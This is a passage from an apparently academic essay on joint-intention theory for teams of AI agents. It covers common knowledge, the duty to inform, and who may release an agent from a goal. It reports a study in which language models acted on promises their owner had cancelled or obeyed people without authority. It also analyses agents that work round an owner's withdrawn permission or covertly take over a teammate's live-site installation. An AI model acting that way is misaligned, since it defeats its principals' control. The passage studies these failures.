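A problem posed by Jim Gray in 1978 shows how strong that assumption is. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour for the trip but may get lost or be captured. On this night, the messenger always gets through. Halpern and Moses ask how long the generals will need to coordinate an attack.

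They never can. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and General B receives it. But A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of "A knows that B knows", and the generals need infinitely many levels.

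Halpern and Moses prove the result by working backwards. Suppose some procedure worked with a certain number of delivered messages. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack whether or not it arrived, so that message was unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn, until none are left. But without any messages, B doesn't know that A wants to attack.

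More generally, if messages can be lost in this way, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it. Even if the generals need not attack at the same time, no procedure can guarantee that if one attacks, the other *eventually* will, except a procedure under which neither ever attacks.

These results concern knowledge. Mutual belief is easier to reach because it doesn't have to be true. Two agents that believe their channel is perfect can mutually believe a report after one exchange, even if the channel is unreliable. But if they think messages may be lost, the backward argument applies to their beliefs too. Smith and Cohen's proof that a report and a reply disband the team assumes that both agents mutually know the messages went through, which the generals cannot establish. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) concludes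 that real systems can only approximate mutual belief.

If agents know their channel may lose messages and reason through what follows, they will believe that no message will ever produce the mutual belief they are supposed to aim at. They are then in the same position as the member who cannot reach anyone.

Halpern and Moses point out that if everyone has access to the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any messages. This makes an expiry date in q useful when teammates can't communicate. If the reason for the joint goal lapses at midnight on Friday, a member that has lost contact is released at the same moment as the others, and all of them know it.

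### Weaker beliefs that can be enough

Even guaranteed delivery does not produce common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, R2 sends D2 an undated message that arrives either at once or after a short delay. R2 must wait out the delay to be sure that D2 has the message. D2 cannot tell whether the message came early or late, so it must wait out another delay to be sure that R2 is sure. Each extra pair of levels of knowledge takes one more delay, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. Halpern and Moses conclude that real systems, which always have some uncertainty of this kind, strictly speaking never attain new common knowledge. They propose weaker conditions, in which everyone comes to know the fact within a fixed interval, eventually, or at a stated time on their own clock. Systems with guaranteed delivery can often meet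 these conditions.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, redefine common knowledge by tying each person's knowledge to an event. When the sender sends a message, she must know that the receiver, when he receives it, will know that she knew when she sent it, and so on. Under this definition, a note carried by a pigeon that takes seven or eight hours but always arrives creates common knowledge. So does meeting someone at a café table, even if one person notices the other a moment earlier. This is a sensible new target for the duty to inform. One message discharges the duty if delivery is certain and the recipient is sure to believe the report, but the sender still needs a reply if the recipient may disagree. The change doesn't help where messages can be lost, because common knowledge then fails under the new definition too.

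In such systems, agents have to accept some risk. Halpern and Moses observe that if messages get through with reasonable probability, it is easy to design a procedure under which, if one general attacks, the other very likely does too. The risk is larger if an adversary chooses which messages to destroy. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a procedure by Varghese and Lynch for this case. One party secretly picks a random number from 1 to R, where R is the number of rounds of messages, and sends it along with its messages. Each party also counts the levels of knowledge about the other it has reached. The two can disagree only if the secret number matches one particular level, so the chance of disagreement is 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no procedure can do better, so cutting the risk to one in a hundred against such an adversary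 takes a hundred rounds.

Friedenberg and Halpern ask instead what beliefs agents need in order to act together. Their answer is action-stamped common belief, which concerns only the moments at which each agent acts. In their example, a building has collapsed, and rescuers go in to prop up the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. They expect the robot in two or three hours, but it takes nearly eight. By then the robot must allow that the rescuers may have given up on it, so there is no ordinary mutual belief in the plan. A robot that required mutual belief would not start, and everyone inside would wait a week for heavier machinery. But the rescuers did believe in the plan *when they propped up the roof*, and the robot believes this when it arrives, which is enough for it to proceed safely.

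Friedenberg and Halpern require that each member, whenever it acts for the group, believes that all members will do their part when they are supposed to. This excludes two bank robbers who strike on the same day, unaware of each other, and succeed only because each happens to disable the half of the security system that the other did not know about. They prove that a group meets this requirement exactly when it has action-stamped common belief that everyone will do their part.

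But like General Y, the rescuers could lose faith in the plan after doing their part and have no duty to tell anyone. To keep the duty to inform, a team would have to count the final report as one of the actions its members are supposed to take.

### Relying on a silent teammate

Mutual belief about the status of the goal matters in the theory because members often lose track of one another. Levesque and colleagues therefore require each member to keep working until the team reaches that belief, even if the member no longer thinks its partner is working. They argue that this persistence is justified because the partner is committed to speaking up and because quitting at the first doubt would wreck the project.

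The danger of collapse exists with any channel, but the partner's commitment limits wasted effort only if reports arrive promptly. If the coding agent may wait until Thursday to report what it learned on Tuesday, the testing agent can lose two days of work without anyone violating the duty, and it can lose more if the report never arrives. The time limits and retries that a designer adds therefore determine how much effort persistence may waste.

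Persistence also requires trust, but two of the theory's claims about suspicion seem to conflict. A member may not quit just because it suspects that its partner has given up the goal, yet Levesque and colleagues admit that suspicion at any level means there is no joint commitment. The two claims concern different suspicions. The testing agent may suspect that the coding agent has found the tax already corrected and is writing its report. The coding agent can still have a weak goal in that case, so the commitment survives. If the testing agent suspects that the coding agent would find this out and say nothing, it no longer believes that the coding agent has even a weak goal. The agents then lack the mutual belief that the definition requires, and Theorems 3 and 4 do not apply to either of them. The coding agent loses its duty to inform under these theorems because its partner doubts that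 it would fulfil that duty. Smith and Cohen's version is less fragile in this respect, because a sincere agent that has made a request has its own commitment to report back, whatever the other agent believes about it.

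## When the reason for the goal disappears or authority is withdrawn

The reason for a goal can disappear while the goal is still unachieved and possible. Condition q, the reason on which a joint goal depends, covers such cases. Suppose the online shop charges the wrong tax on only one line of goods, and the team is correcting it because the shop sells those goods. On Wednesday, only the coding agent reads that the sole supplier has closed. The team can still correct the tax, but nobody will need the correction.

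An agent working alone could stop at once, because it may drop a persistent goal when it believes that q, the reason for the goal, is false. Levesque and colleagues mostly had in mind cases where an agent has one goal because it has another. For example, an agent that is rewriting code to correct the tax may stop rewriting it once it drops the goal of correcting the tax. In a team, it is less obvious that one member's belief should be enough, and there have been two answers in the theory.

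### The 1990 rule and the later one

In the 1990 definition, q appears only in the UNTIL clause of the joint persistent goal. Each member must have a weak goal until the team *mutually* believes that q is false, and q appears in none of the three cases of the weak goal. The coding agent's private belief that q is false therefore does not release it. Because it believes neither that the tax is right nor that it never will be, it can have a weak goal only by still wanting the tax corrected.

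That belief does not commit it to telling anyone either, since the theorems behind the duty to inform cover only achievement and impossibility. The coding agent has a motive to speak, because mutual belief that the reason has gone would release it from the commitment, but it could also finish the useless correction without telling anyone. This would be wasteful but coherent, because a rational agent can keep wanting something after the original reason has gone, although it cannot want what it believes impossible.

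Smith and Cohen's 1996 version adds a fourth case to the weak goal:

```
∨ [(BEL x ¬q) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y ¬q))]
```

A member that believes q is false may now stop wanting p, provided it wants the team to mutually believe that q is false. The coding agent can stop work on Wednesday, but it must tell the others that the reason for the work no longer holds.

| Commitment of a member that privately believes q false and p still open | May it stop at once? | Must it tell the others? |
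|---|---|---|
| Individual persistent goal | Yes | No |
| Joint goal, 1990 definition | No | No |
| Joint goal, later definition | Yes | Yes, if it stops |

The words "if it stops" are needed because the four cases are alternatives. A member that believes q is false but still wants p satisfies the first case, so it may keep working without telling its teammates. Kumar (2006), in *A Formal Semantics of Teamwork and Multi-agent Conversations*, interprets the definition more strictly, so that the belief alone gives the member a goal to inform. Kumar relies on this interpretation in a proof, but the formula does not support it. A designer who wants the stricter rule can restrict the first case to members that do not believe q is false.

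Kumar also makes the commitments in the other three cases depend on q. If the testing agent is about to report that its tests have finished and learns that nobody needs them any more, it no longer has to make that report. It must still report that the reason has gone, because that commitment does not depend on q.

### Authority as the reason

The reason for a joint goal, q, can include the owner's authority. When the owner asks for something and an agent confirms, the owner's commitment becomes that reason, so q is roughly "the owner still wants this".

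Outside a team, a person whose reason for a goal disappears need not tell anyone. Smith and colleagues describe a bystander who sees someone loaded with packages struggling at a door, says "Let me help you", and reaches for the handle. The bystander's goal depends on believing that the other person wants the door open. A bystander who stops believing this may leave without saying anything, and the person with the packages need not announce a change of mind. If the two were a team, each would have to tell the other about such a change.

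Making the owner's commitment the reason for the goal also lets the owner release the agents from it, a power the agents lack. Smith and Cohen compare two ways of leaving a task in Winograd and Flores's model of conversation. If the requester withdraws, the other party may drop the goal, because the goal was relative to the requester's commitment. If the other party reneges, announcing that it will never want to do the task, the team also breaks up, but the reason for the goal still holds. This is desertion, but the theory cannot count it as a violation.

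However, the exact wording of q matters. Kumar proves a version of the team-forming theorem in which the joint goal depends on both the requester's commitment and the requester's own reason for it. Suppose the owner wants the tax corrected because of an inspection on Monday, and the coding agent reads that the inspection is off. q is now false, so the agent may stop and report this, even if the owner still wants the correction. In Smith and Cohen's version, q is the owner's commitment alone, so the owner decides whether the work should stop.

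A more serious limitation is that the failure of q permits an agent to stop but does not require it to. Kumar's software agents behaved more strictly. In one test, an agent was switching on three simulated lights because it was dark outside. Kumar paused it halfway, changed its belief about the darkness and restarted it. The agent immediately dropped the goal and every subordinate goal it had adopted to achieve it. Kumar describes this as the behaviour the theory predicts, but the definition would also have allowed the agent to keep switching on lights. A designer who uses q to represent authority therefore needs a further rule that an agent must not act on a goal once it believes its authority for that goal has gone.

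Suppose the owner still wants the right tax but withdraws permission for one step, forbidding the release agent to touch the live site this week. If q for the *installation* is "the owner permits it", the release agent may drop the installation, but it will look for another way to reach the larger goal. Kumar's agent did this when a switch was faulty. After two failed attempts it gave up on that switch, returned to the larger goal and tried the alternatives in its plan before concluding that the goal was impossible. This persistence is useful when a switch is broken, but after a permission is withdrawn it leads the agent to look for a way around the owner's decision, unless the restriction covers the alternatives too.

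### Three ways for authority to end

Suppose the owner tells the coding agent on Wednesday to abandon the correction, and tells nobody else. Under the 1990 definition, the coding agent must still want the correction until the whole team mutually believes that the owner does not, which is a strange response to an order to stop. Under the later definition, it may stop, but must then tell the testing and release agents. The owner has the same duty to inform the team, and telling one agent is not enough. If the owner had posted the order where all three agents read it and each knew the others had read it, the commitment would have ended immediately.

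Neither definition settles what the coding agent may do before the others know. It may stop, finish what it is doing or, as far as the theory is concerned, start something new. Since the coding agent's report has no deadline, the release agent might install an unwanted version that afternoon in good faith. A usable stop order would also have to require any agent that receives it to start nothing it cannot undo and to report the order before doing other work.

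An authorization can also expire. If the expiry date is written into q, nobody needs to send a message when it passes, provided everyone knows the date and shares a clock. If the owner gave the date only to the release agent, the expiry is as private as a stop order sent to one agent. An extension has to be a new request to all the agents. If the authorization ends at midnight on Friday and the owner quietly extends it for the release agent, the other two agents will believe the work is over and have no reason to watch for its results.

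The tax is also still wrong after expiry. An agent that wanted it corrected for its own reasons keeps that individual goal, just as a requester in Smith and Cohen's account may keep its goal after a refusal. The end of the joint goal removes the agent's obligation to finish the work but does not prohibit it from doing so.

Finally, the coding agent may decide that the correction no longer matters, perhaps because sales of the taxed goods are so low. If q is "the owner still wants this", the agent has learned nothing about q, so it is still bound and leaving would be desertion. If q is "the correction is still worth making", the agent now believes q is false, and under the later definition it may stop as long as it tells the others. Members of two teams doing identical work can therefore have very different freedom to leave, depending on how someone phrased the reason.

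### Vague reasons and convenient beliefs

A reason such as "worth making" is also vague enough for members to disagree about it indefinitely. Under the 1990 definition, a member that doubts the reason must then keep working, but under the later one it may stop and keep arguing while the others do its share. If the team words the reason, q, so that it no longer holds when members cannot resolve a disagreement, a member that wants to leave can do so by refusing to agree.

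Neither definition requires a member to have good evidence for its beliefs. If a task is tedious, it is convenient to believe that nobody needs it any more, and under the later definition that belief is enough to let the member stop. The 1990 definition gives some protection, because a member that convinces itself that q is false must still want p until it has persuaded the others. But the member can instead convince itself that p is impossible, which lets it drop p under both definitions.

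An agent intent on finishing has the opposite bias. It may read "hold off on the tax thing" as a remark about priorities and conclude that the owner still wants the correction. Since it does not believe that q is false, neither definition requires it to stop or to mention the remark. For authority, this error is the more dangerous one, because the agent keeps acting without permission while the owner believes the order has taken effect.

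Both errors are less likely when members can check whether the reason for the goal still holds. For example, the reason could be "the owner's approval is marked as active on the status page" instead of "the owner still wants this". The first describes what the owner wants less accurately, but two agents that read the same page will usually agree on whether it is true. The owner then has to keep the page up to date.

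### Who can release an agent

The definitions let any member judge that q is false, on any evidence. If the coding agent wrongly concludes that the owner has lost interest, it may stop, but it must then try to get the whole team to believe this. The owner, who is on the team, knows it is false, so the mutual belief cannot form, and the agent's report gives the owner a chance to correct the mistake. If the owner were outside the team, the three agents could convince one another that the owner had lost interest, and their commitment would end while the owner was still waiting for the result.

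*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower rule for promises owed to one person, called the creditor. Only the creditor, a delegate the creditor has named, or someone the operator's policy authorizes has *standing* over the promise. Rank does not give someone standing, so a manager's "don't bother" has no force by default. If Alice is the creditor, a colleague's "Alice told me she doesn't need it" is only evidence of what she wants, and the agent should check with her. In the terms of joint-intention theory, q is "Alice still wants this", and the rule limits whose word settles whether q is false.

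Wei and colleagues tested whether language models follow this rule in a simulated company chat. Alice asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. Someone later cancels. The researchers varied who spoke, how directly, whether a written policy stated who could cancel, and whether one step or twenty passed before the condition was met. This gave 1,440 episodes, and they reserved 1,080 of them for the results.

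They counted two kinds of error: carrying out a promise after someone with standing had released it, and dropping a promise on the word of someone without standing, without asking Alice. The table gives the percentage of runs with each error, first without the policy and then with it. The figures for wrongly dropped promises are net of the rate at which each model dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, so they can be negative.

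| Model | Carried out a released promise | Wrongly dropped a promise | Acted when a colleague reversed Alice's cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 9 → 7 | 94 → 89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 11 → −1 | 100 → 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | −3 → −11 | 67 → 44 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 → 49 | 22 → −3 | 72 → 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 33 → −4 | 72 → 11 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 → 0 | 11 → −16 | 8 → 0 |

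Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol kept track of cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague cancelled directly and in 97% when the manager did. For gpt-6.1-sol, the rates were 83% and 100%. gpt-6.1-sol checked a colleague's second-hand report with Alice in 89% of runs but never checked one from the manager.

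The two errors have different remedies. The policy largely stopped models from obeying people without standing, but it did little for models that lost track of a cancellation. Four models tended to override cancellations, and three of them became more likely to do so when shown a record of whom the promise was owed to, because the record still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding the promise's current status to the record sharply reduced this error in most of these models.

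Wei and colleagues also let five models keep their own record of promises and changes. Gemma then carried out promises it had been released from in 4% of runs, down from 53%. But when someone without standing cancelled a promise, the models without the policy recorded the cancellation as genuine in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the record and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone.

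The study also tested something very close to the duty to inform. When Alice's delegate cancels, the promise is released, but Alice may not know. Without the policy, no model told her in more than 19% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol never did. With the policy, which explicitly required telling her, gpt-6.1-sol did so in 88% of runs and Qwen3.5-9B in only 16%. gpt-6.1-sol never carried out a released promise in either condition, so a model can track a release reliably and still fail to tell the person who needs to know. The chats were scripted and only Alice could reply, so the rates may differ in real workplaces.

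## Whether the duty covers doing more than one's part

The duty to inform binds members that think the goal is finished. A member that does more than its part usually thinks the goal is still open. This gives a short argument against using the duty to limit initiative:

1. A member comes under the duty only if it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible or, under the later definition, that the reason for the goal has gone.
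2. A member that works outside its role to serve the goal normally believes none of these things.
3. So working outside its role does not normally bring a member under the duty.

The first premise follows from the definitions. Beliefs about p activate Theorems 3 and 4, and neither theorem refers to roles. An agent that quietly does a teammate's job has the most ordinary kind of weak goal, since it does not believe that p is true and wants it to be.

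The second premise is a generalisation with exceptions. The coding agent might find on Wednesday that the checkout page already charges the right tax, and use the time saved to rewrite the address form. It must then report that the tax is right, but it would have to do so even if it had spent the time doing nothing. The report need not mention the form. So even in this case, the duty is to report what the agent has learned about the goal, and it doesn't cover the extra work.

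### Commitment to the whole goal

The theory also gives members a reason to do more than their part. By Theorem 2, getting the tax right on the live site is as much the testing agent's goal as the release agent's.

Members of a team can be committed to each other's success even when only one of them is supposed to act. Kumar considers two agents that are jointly committed to one of them moving a chair out of a room. The other agent is then also committed to the chair being moved, and may open a closed door without being asked. A one-way promise would not have this effect, because the agent that receives a promise need not share the commitment. Smith and Cohen likewise say that when a team's joint goal requires each member to do something, each is committed to the others' success.

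Levesque and colleagues conclude that an agent's plans must include its partner's actions as well as its own, although only its own intentions lead it to act. They also predict that an agent that has done its part and sees its partner struggling will want to redo that part, "to get the whole thing right". For example, if the release agent cannot open the file it received from the testing agent, the testing agent will want to produce the file again. The prediction does not extend to the testing agent installing the file for the release agent, though Theorem 2 does not rule that out.

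In one situation the theory goes further and requires a member to do more than its part. Suppose the testing agent believes that the tax will be right by Friday only if it installs the new version itself. While it has the joint goal, it can choose only courses of events that it believes possible and in which the tax is right by Friday. It installs the version in all of them, so it cannot choose to stay within its role.

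Cohen and Levesque argued for teams partly because teams are robust to failure, and a team whose members never helped each other would survive fewer failures, so none of this is a mistake in the theory. But if each member is supposed to care about everything, something else has to limit what each member may do. The best candidates within the theory are joint intention, the rule against obstructing a partner, and joint goals for individual steps.

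### What the members believe they are doing

A joint intention is stricter than a joint goal because the members must mutually believe throughout that they are doing a particular action together. A member that secretly does something else no longer believes this, so the mutual belief fails.

Suppose the four members of the shop's team jointly intend to write the correction, run the full set of tests and install the result. If the testing agent runs only the tests that concern tax, it knows that the team is no longer doing what it set out to do. Whatever the team installs that day, it will not have carried out its joint intention. The joint intention requires the full set of tests, a restriction that the joint goal of charging the right tax does not contain.

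Whether the testing agent must tell anyone depends on the time left. If two days remain, the team could still start again properly, so the intended action is neither done nor impossible, and the duty does not arise. The testing agent still has a motive to speak, because restarting requires the others. If only four hours remain and the full tests take five, the intended action is impossible. Because the testing agent knows how long the tests take, it has the duty even before it skips any.

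A more serious weakness is that the mutual belief covers only the action as the team has described it. If the members jointly intend "to get the corrected version live", they are still doing that when the testing agent installs it. A joint intention also does not exclude other activity, because the logic of Levesque and colleagues allows several events to happen at the same moment. The coding agent can therefore rewrite the address form while the team carries on with the action it intended.

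The members also do not need to follow each other's progress closely. Kumar notes that agents that jointly intend a sequence of actions do not have to reach mutual belief after each one, and may contribute privately where that is compatible with the whole sequence. The agent responsible for a step does need to know when the previous step is over, when it is doing its own, and when it has finished. A team can choose to establish mutual belief after every step, but Kumar regards the overhead as undesirable for many joint actions.

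### Obstructing a partner

Team members who jointly intend an action with several parts want all the parts done. Levesque and colleagues infer that no member will intentionally make another member's part impossible. They rely again on the consistency requirement, under which an agent cannot choose both that its partner does something and that its partner can never do it.

This would stop the testing agent from deleting the release agent's access to the live site, or from using up an installation slot that only one agent can have. It also applies to well-meant interference, because the inconsistency doesn't depend on the agent's motive.

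But the rule covers only what the agent foresees, and a language-model agent may start a second set of tests without detecting that it shares a database with the first. The rule also covers only actions that make a teammate's part impossible. If the second set spoils the results of the first, the testing agent loses five hours rerunning its tests, but the rule is still satisfied because its part remains possible.

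The rule also does not apply when taking over is most tempting. If the release agent has crashed for good, its part is already impossible, so no other member can make it impossible. A member that believes this is not bound by the rule, and if nobody has made the release agent's part a joint goal in its own right, that member may have nothing it must report.

### A joint goal for each step

Teams can therefore make each step a joint goal. For installing the new version, that goal might be "the release agent has installed it". If another member discovers that the release agent never will, that member has a duty to inform the team, because this goal is impossible even though the larger goal can still be achieved.

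The theory allows joint goals that specify who acts. In Smith and Cohen's account, when a request and a confirmation create a joint goal, the goal is for a *particular* agent to do the action.

Tambe argues in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* that teammates should share more than an overall goal because, as Jennings had observed, members who share only that goal may pursue different solutions that cancel each other out. Tambe's STEAM system therefore builds a hierarchy of intentions, one for each step. When the team sees that it can't achieve a step it jointly intends, it forms a joint intention to replan, and a member may then volunteer for the work.

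However, a step that only one member carries out gets only an *individual* intention in STEAM. The other members track whether that member intends to do it, but they don't need to know how. Installing the new version is such a step, so a designer who copied STEAM's hierarchy would have to add a joint goal for it, which the theory permits.

The duty also depends on who shares the goal. If the owner asked the release agent to install the new version and the release agent confirmed, the joint goal binds those two. The testing agent was not part of that exchange, so it does not come under any duty if it learns that the release agent has crashed, and it does not abandon any commitment to the installation if it gets in the release agent's way.

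Finally, a stalled agent may still finish. After an hour of silence, the testing agent may suspect that the release agent never will, but the duty applies only once it believes this. A refusal would be clearer, since the requester would then know that this agent will not do the job. A time limit in the goal also helps. If the goal is "the release agent has installed the new version by noon on Friday", and the live site still has the old one at noon, anyone who can see the site and a clock knows that this goal is impossible.

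### The stalled release

In the shop's team, much depends on which of these commitments the members have. At eleven on Thursday morning, the testing agent reports that all its tests have passed and hands the corrected version to the release agent. At two o'clock, the live site still has the old version, and the release agent has not answered two messages. The testing agent has a password for the live site, because some of its tests place orders there. The deadline is midnight on Friday.

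In fact the release agent is copying the shop's order records before it changes anything. The copying takes four hours, and the release agent does not read messages during that time. The testing agent does not know this.

Suppose the team is jointly committed to only one overall goal, having the right tax on the live site by Friday. The testing agent believes this is still possible and still wants it, so it has nothing to report. It is allowed to use its password to install the new version. If it were sure nobody else would install it in time, it would have to choose to do so itself.

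By ten past two, the site charges the right tax. The testing agent now believes the goal is achieved and must make this a mutual belief, but it has no deadline. The release agent is still copying records, and its copy will include orders taxed both the old way and the new way. The members didn't agree on any of this, although each has done what the joint goal requires.

Tambe reports a similar incident among simulated helicopter pilots that did not yet have the STEAM model. While their company was evading an enemy vehicle, one pilot destroyed it with gunfire and told nobody, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed. A duty to inform would have prevented the detour, but it would not have required the pilot to consult anyone before firing.

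Suppose the whole team is also jointly committed to the *release agent* installing the new version by Friday. By Theorem 2, the testing agent has this as a persistent goal too. If it thinks the release agent is merely slow, and knows that installing the version first would leave the release agent with nothing to install, it cannot choose to install it first. The overall goal alone could lead the testing agent to take over the installation, but the joint goal for this step prevents that.

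The theory does not restrain every kind of help. An agent cannot intend another agent's actions, as Kumar points out, but it can be committed to them and act on that commitment. The testing agent might restart the release agent to try to get it moving, just as the other agent in Kumar's example opens the door. That would destroy three hours of copying but would not make the installation impossible, so the theory does not forbid it.

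If the testing agent instead concludes that the release agent cannot recover by Friday, it drops the goal for the step and must tell the others that the step is impossible. The per-step approach is meant to produce this outcome. In this case the conclusion is wrong, and the message gives the release agent or the owner a chance to correct it. But the overall goal is still open, and the duty does not require the testing agent to wait for an answer, so it could install the version before anyone has read its message.

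This depends on the step's goal naming the release agent. If the goal is only that somebody has installed the new version, the testing agent can achieve it alone, and the situation is the same as with one overall goal.

**The action in detail.** Lastly, suppose the members jointly intend a full sequence: the coding agent writes the correction, then the testing agent runs all the tests, then the release agent installs the result. The logic of Levesque and colleagues can express this exactly. The formula (AGT x e) means that x is the *only* agent of the events e, and (DONE x a) means that a has just happened and x was its only agent. Writing r for the release agent and t for the testing agent:

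```
(DONE r install)  =  (HAPPENED install) ∧ (AGT r install)
```

If the testing agent installs the change, (DONE t install) is true and (DONE r install) is false. The site charges the right tax, but the team has not done what it jointly intended. Installing the change covertly also destroys the mutual belief that the team is carrying out the sequence. So while the release agent can still do its part, the testing agent cannot deliberately take that part away and keep the joint intention. Once the testing agent believes that the release agent will never do its part, it must tell its teammates that the whole sequence is impossible.

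| What the team is committed to | The testing agent thinks the release agent is slow | The testing agent thinks the release agent cannot recover by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The right tax by Friday | May install the version; nothing to report until the tax is right | May install it, and must choose to if it believes nothing else will work; nothing to report until the tax is right |
| Also, the release agent installs the version by Friday | May help, but may not knowingly prevent the release agent's installation | Must report that this step is impossible; may install the version before anyone replies |
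| Also, the full sequence with a named agent for each part | As above, and a covert installation breaks the joint intention | Must report that the sequence is impossible; may install the version before anyone replies |

The detailed version gives the most protection, but one crash makes the joint intention impossible. The team then falls back on the overall goal, which does not say who should install anything. The members could prevent this by including a substitute from the start, since the logic can express conditional actions such as "if the release agent has not begun by noon on Friday, the testing agent installs the version." Levesque and colleagues warn that an agent can perform a conditional action without knowing whether the condition was true. The team would therefore need a condition that both agents can check. Otherwise, the testing agent might take over at noon even though the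 release agent had begun at 11:55.

Even with one overall goal, a separate rule about roles would change the result, because the testing agent's commitment would then give it a reason to speak. Suppose the owner has forbidden the testing agent to touch the live site, and the agent is certain it will obey. If it also believes that the release agent cannot recover and that nobody else can help, it believes the goal is impossible and must report this. If it thinks the owner could still find someone to do the installation, telling the owner is the obvious way to pursue the goal. The duty to inform works well with a rule that limits roles, but does not itself impose such a limit.

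### The verdict on acting alone

The answer therefore differs among the four ways of acting alone under the bare theory, in which teammates have a joint persistent goal for the outcome but no joint goals for the steps and no agreed plan.

The only action the duty forbids is stopping without telling anyone. If the coding agent believes the tax is already right, it may close its session, but it must remain committed to telling the others.

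The bare theory allows an agent to change the agreed plan. The testing agent can replace the full tests with a shorter set, because the joint goal covers only the tax, unless it believes the change will make the right tax impossible. But when it tells the release agent "pass", knowing that the release agent will take this to mean the full tests passed, it breaks Smith and Cohen's sincerity assumption. That assumption is about honest messages and would apply equally to two agents with no joint goal. Theories that make the plan itself part of the commitment address the change more fully.

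The bare theory encourages a member to take over another member's part, and requires it as a last resort. The release agent that runs the tests after an hour of silence is acting on the commitment that Theorem 2 gives it. The theory would rule this out only if the release agent expected the duplicate tests to ruin the team's chance of success. An implemented system can add procedures for deciding when a role has failed and who should fill it.

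Whether the theory gives an agent a reason to add work that nobody asked for depends on how the joint goal is worded. If the goal is that the shop calculates tax correctly, a better address form contributes nothing, and the theory allows the agent to add one but gives it no reason to. If the goal is that every customer pays the right tax, mistyped postcodes are an obstacle, and the coding agent has the same reason to rewrite the form as to correct the calculation. The owner may have thought of the second wording as a more careful description of the same small job, but it gives an agent committed to the whole goal a much larger one.

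## Agreed plans and group decisions as limits on acting alone

A joint persistent goal commits a team to an outcome but not to a way of reaching it. In *On Being Responsible*, Jennings argued, against Levesque and colleagues, that this commitment is not enough for joint action. Two agents may want the same result but never act together because each has other things to do and they cannot agree on how to achieve it. Jennings therefore added a second commitment, to the agreed plan. Later work on shared plans adds a rule about who may change a plan.

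### Commitment to the plan

The idea came out of a practical failure that Jennings (1992) describes in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*. In an earlier system, GRATE, agents managed an electricity network. When something unexpected happened, they kept working on goals that a teammate knew were obsolete. They dropped requests in favour of more important tasks without telling whoever had asked, and waited for results from tasks that others had abandoned.

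Jennings's remedy is called joint responsibility. In simplified notation, for a team G and a goal p:

```
(JOINT-RESPONSIBILITY G p)  =  (MB G (JPG G p))
                               ∧ (MB G (SOLUTION-COMMITMENT G p))
                               ∧ (MB G each member can and will contribute)
```

The last line excludes free riders, who would add to the coordination effort and do none of the work. The middle line is the new commitment. The members mutually believe that they need a common plan, even if they don't have one yet. Once they have one, each member carries out its own steps until it believes there is a reason to drop the plan, and then it aims to make that belief mutual. The duty to inform therefore covers the plan as well as the goal.

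Jennings and Mamdani (1999), in *Using joint responsibility to co-ordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, illustrate the grounds for dropping each commitment with agents that diagnose faults in an electricity network:

| Commitment | A member may drop it on believing that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal is achieved | Another agent has already found the faulty parts |
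| Goal | The reason for it has gone | The alarms did not mean a fault |
| Goal | It will never be achieved | Too few alarm messages arrive for a diagnosis |
| Plan | The plan no longer leads to the goal | The network has changed so much that any diagnosis will be wrong |
| Plan | Some step cannot be carried out | The monitoring agent has lost its data feed |
| Plan | Some step was not carried out as agreed | An agent was busy with another task and missed its slot |

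A member may also drop the plan if its result already exists, or if a teammate has dropped it, so one agent's discovery can halt the whole team. Jennings separated commitment to the goal from commitment to the plan because a team normally goes back to planning when it loses its plan but is finished when it loses its goal.

*Commitments and Conventions* (1993) uses "convention" for a means of monitoring commitments as circumstances change. Under the convention described here, a committed member does its agreed steps at the right times and keeps checking that they still make sense. If they do not, it suspends its part of the joint work, looks for a remedy it can apply itself, and tells the others that it is no longer committed, why, and what remedy it proposes.

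Joint responsibility closes one of the gaps in the bare theory. Under the bare theory, the testing agent could run only the tax tests when two days remain before the shop's deadline, and it would have no duty to report this. Under joint responsibility, it must report that it did not carry out a step as agreed. If it installs the new version itself, it must also report that the release agent's step will not happen as planned.

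But the testing agent needs nobody's consent. In one of Jennings's examples, an agent that has agreed to refine a plan for restoring the power supply decides, after a major incident, to draw up a new plan instead. It has violated the agreement and must tell its partner, but it does not need the partner's approval. Jennings also leaves open how a team adopts a plan. One agent may plan for everyone, or the members may vote or require consensus.

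The definition restricts work that nobody asked for even less. Jennings counts deliberately avoiding a disruptive act as a contribution to the team, and an act is disruptive if it would stop the team from reaching its goal by the means in use. But a member can qualify either by doing a step or by holding back. The coding agent qualifies by writing the tax correction, whether or not it holds back from anything else.

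### The GRATE* experiments

Jennings built joint responsibility into a new system, GRATE*, and tested it in a simulation based on a real application in northern Spain, where three agents diagnose faults in the electricity network. A monitoring agent detects the fault and keeps watching the network, a second agent works out which area has lost power, and a diagnosis agent pinpoints the faulty parts. The joint work took 68 cycles of simulated time when nothing disrupted it.

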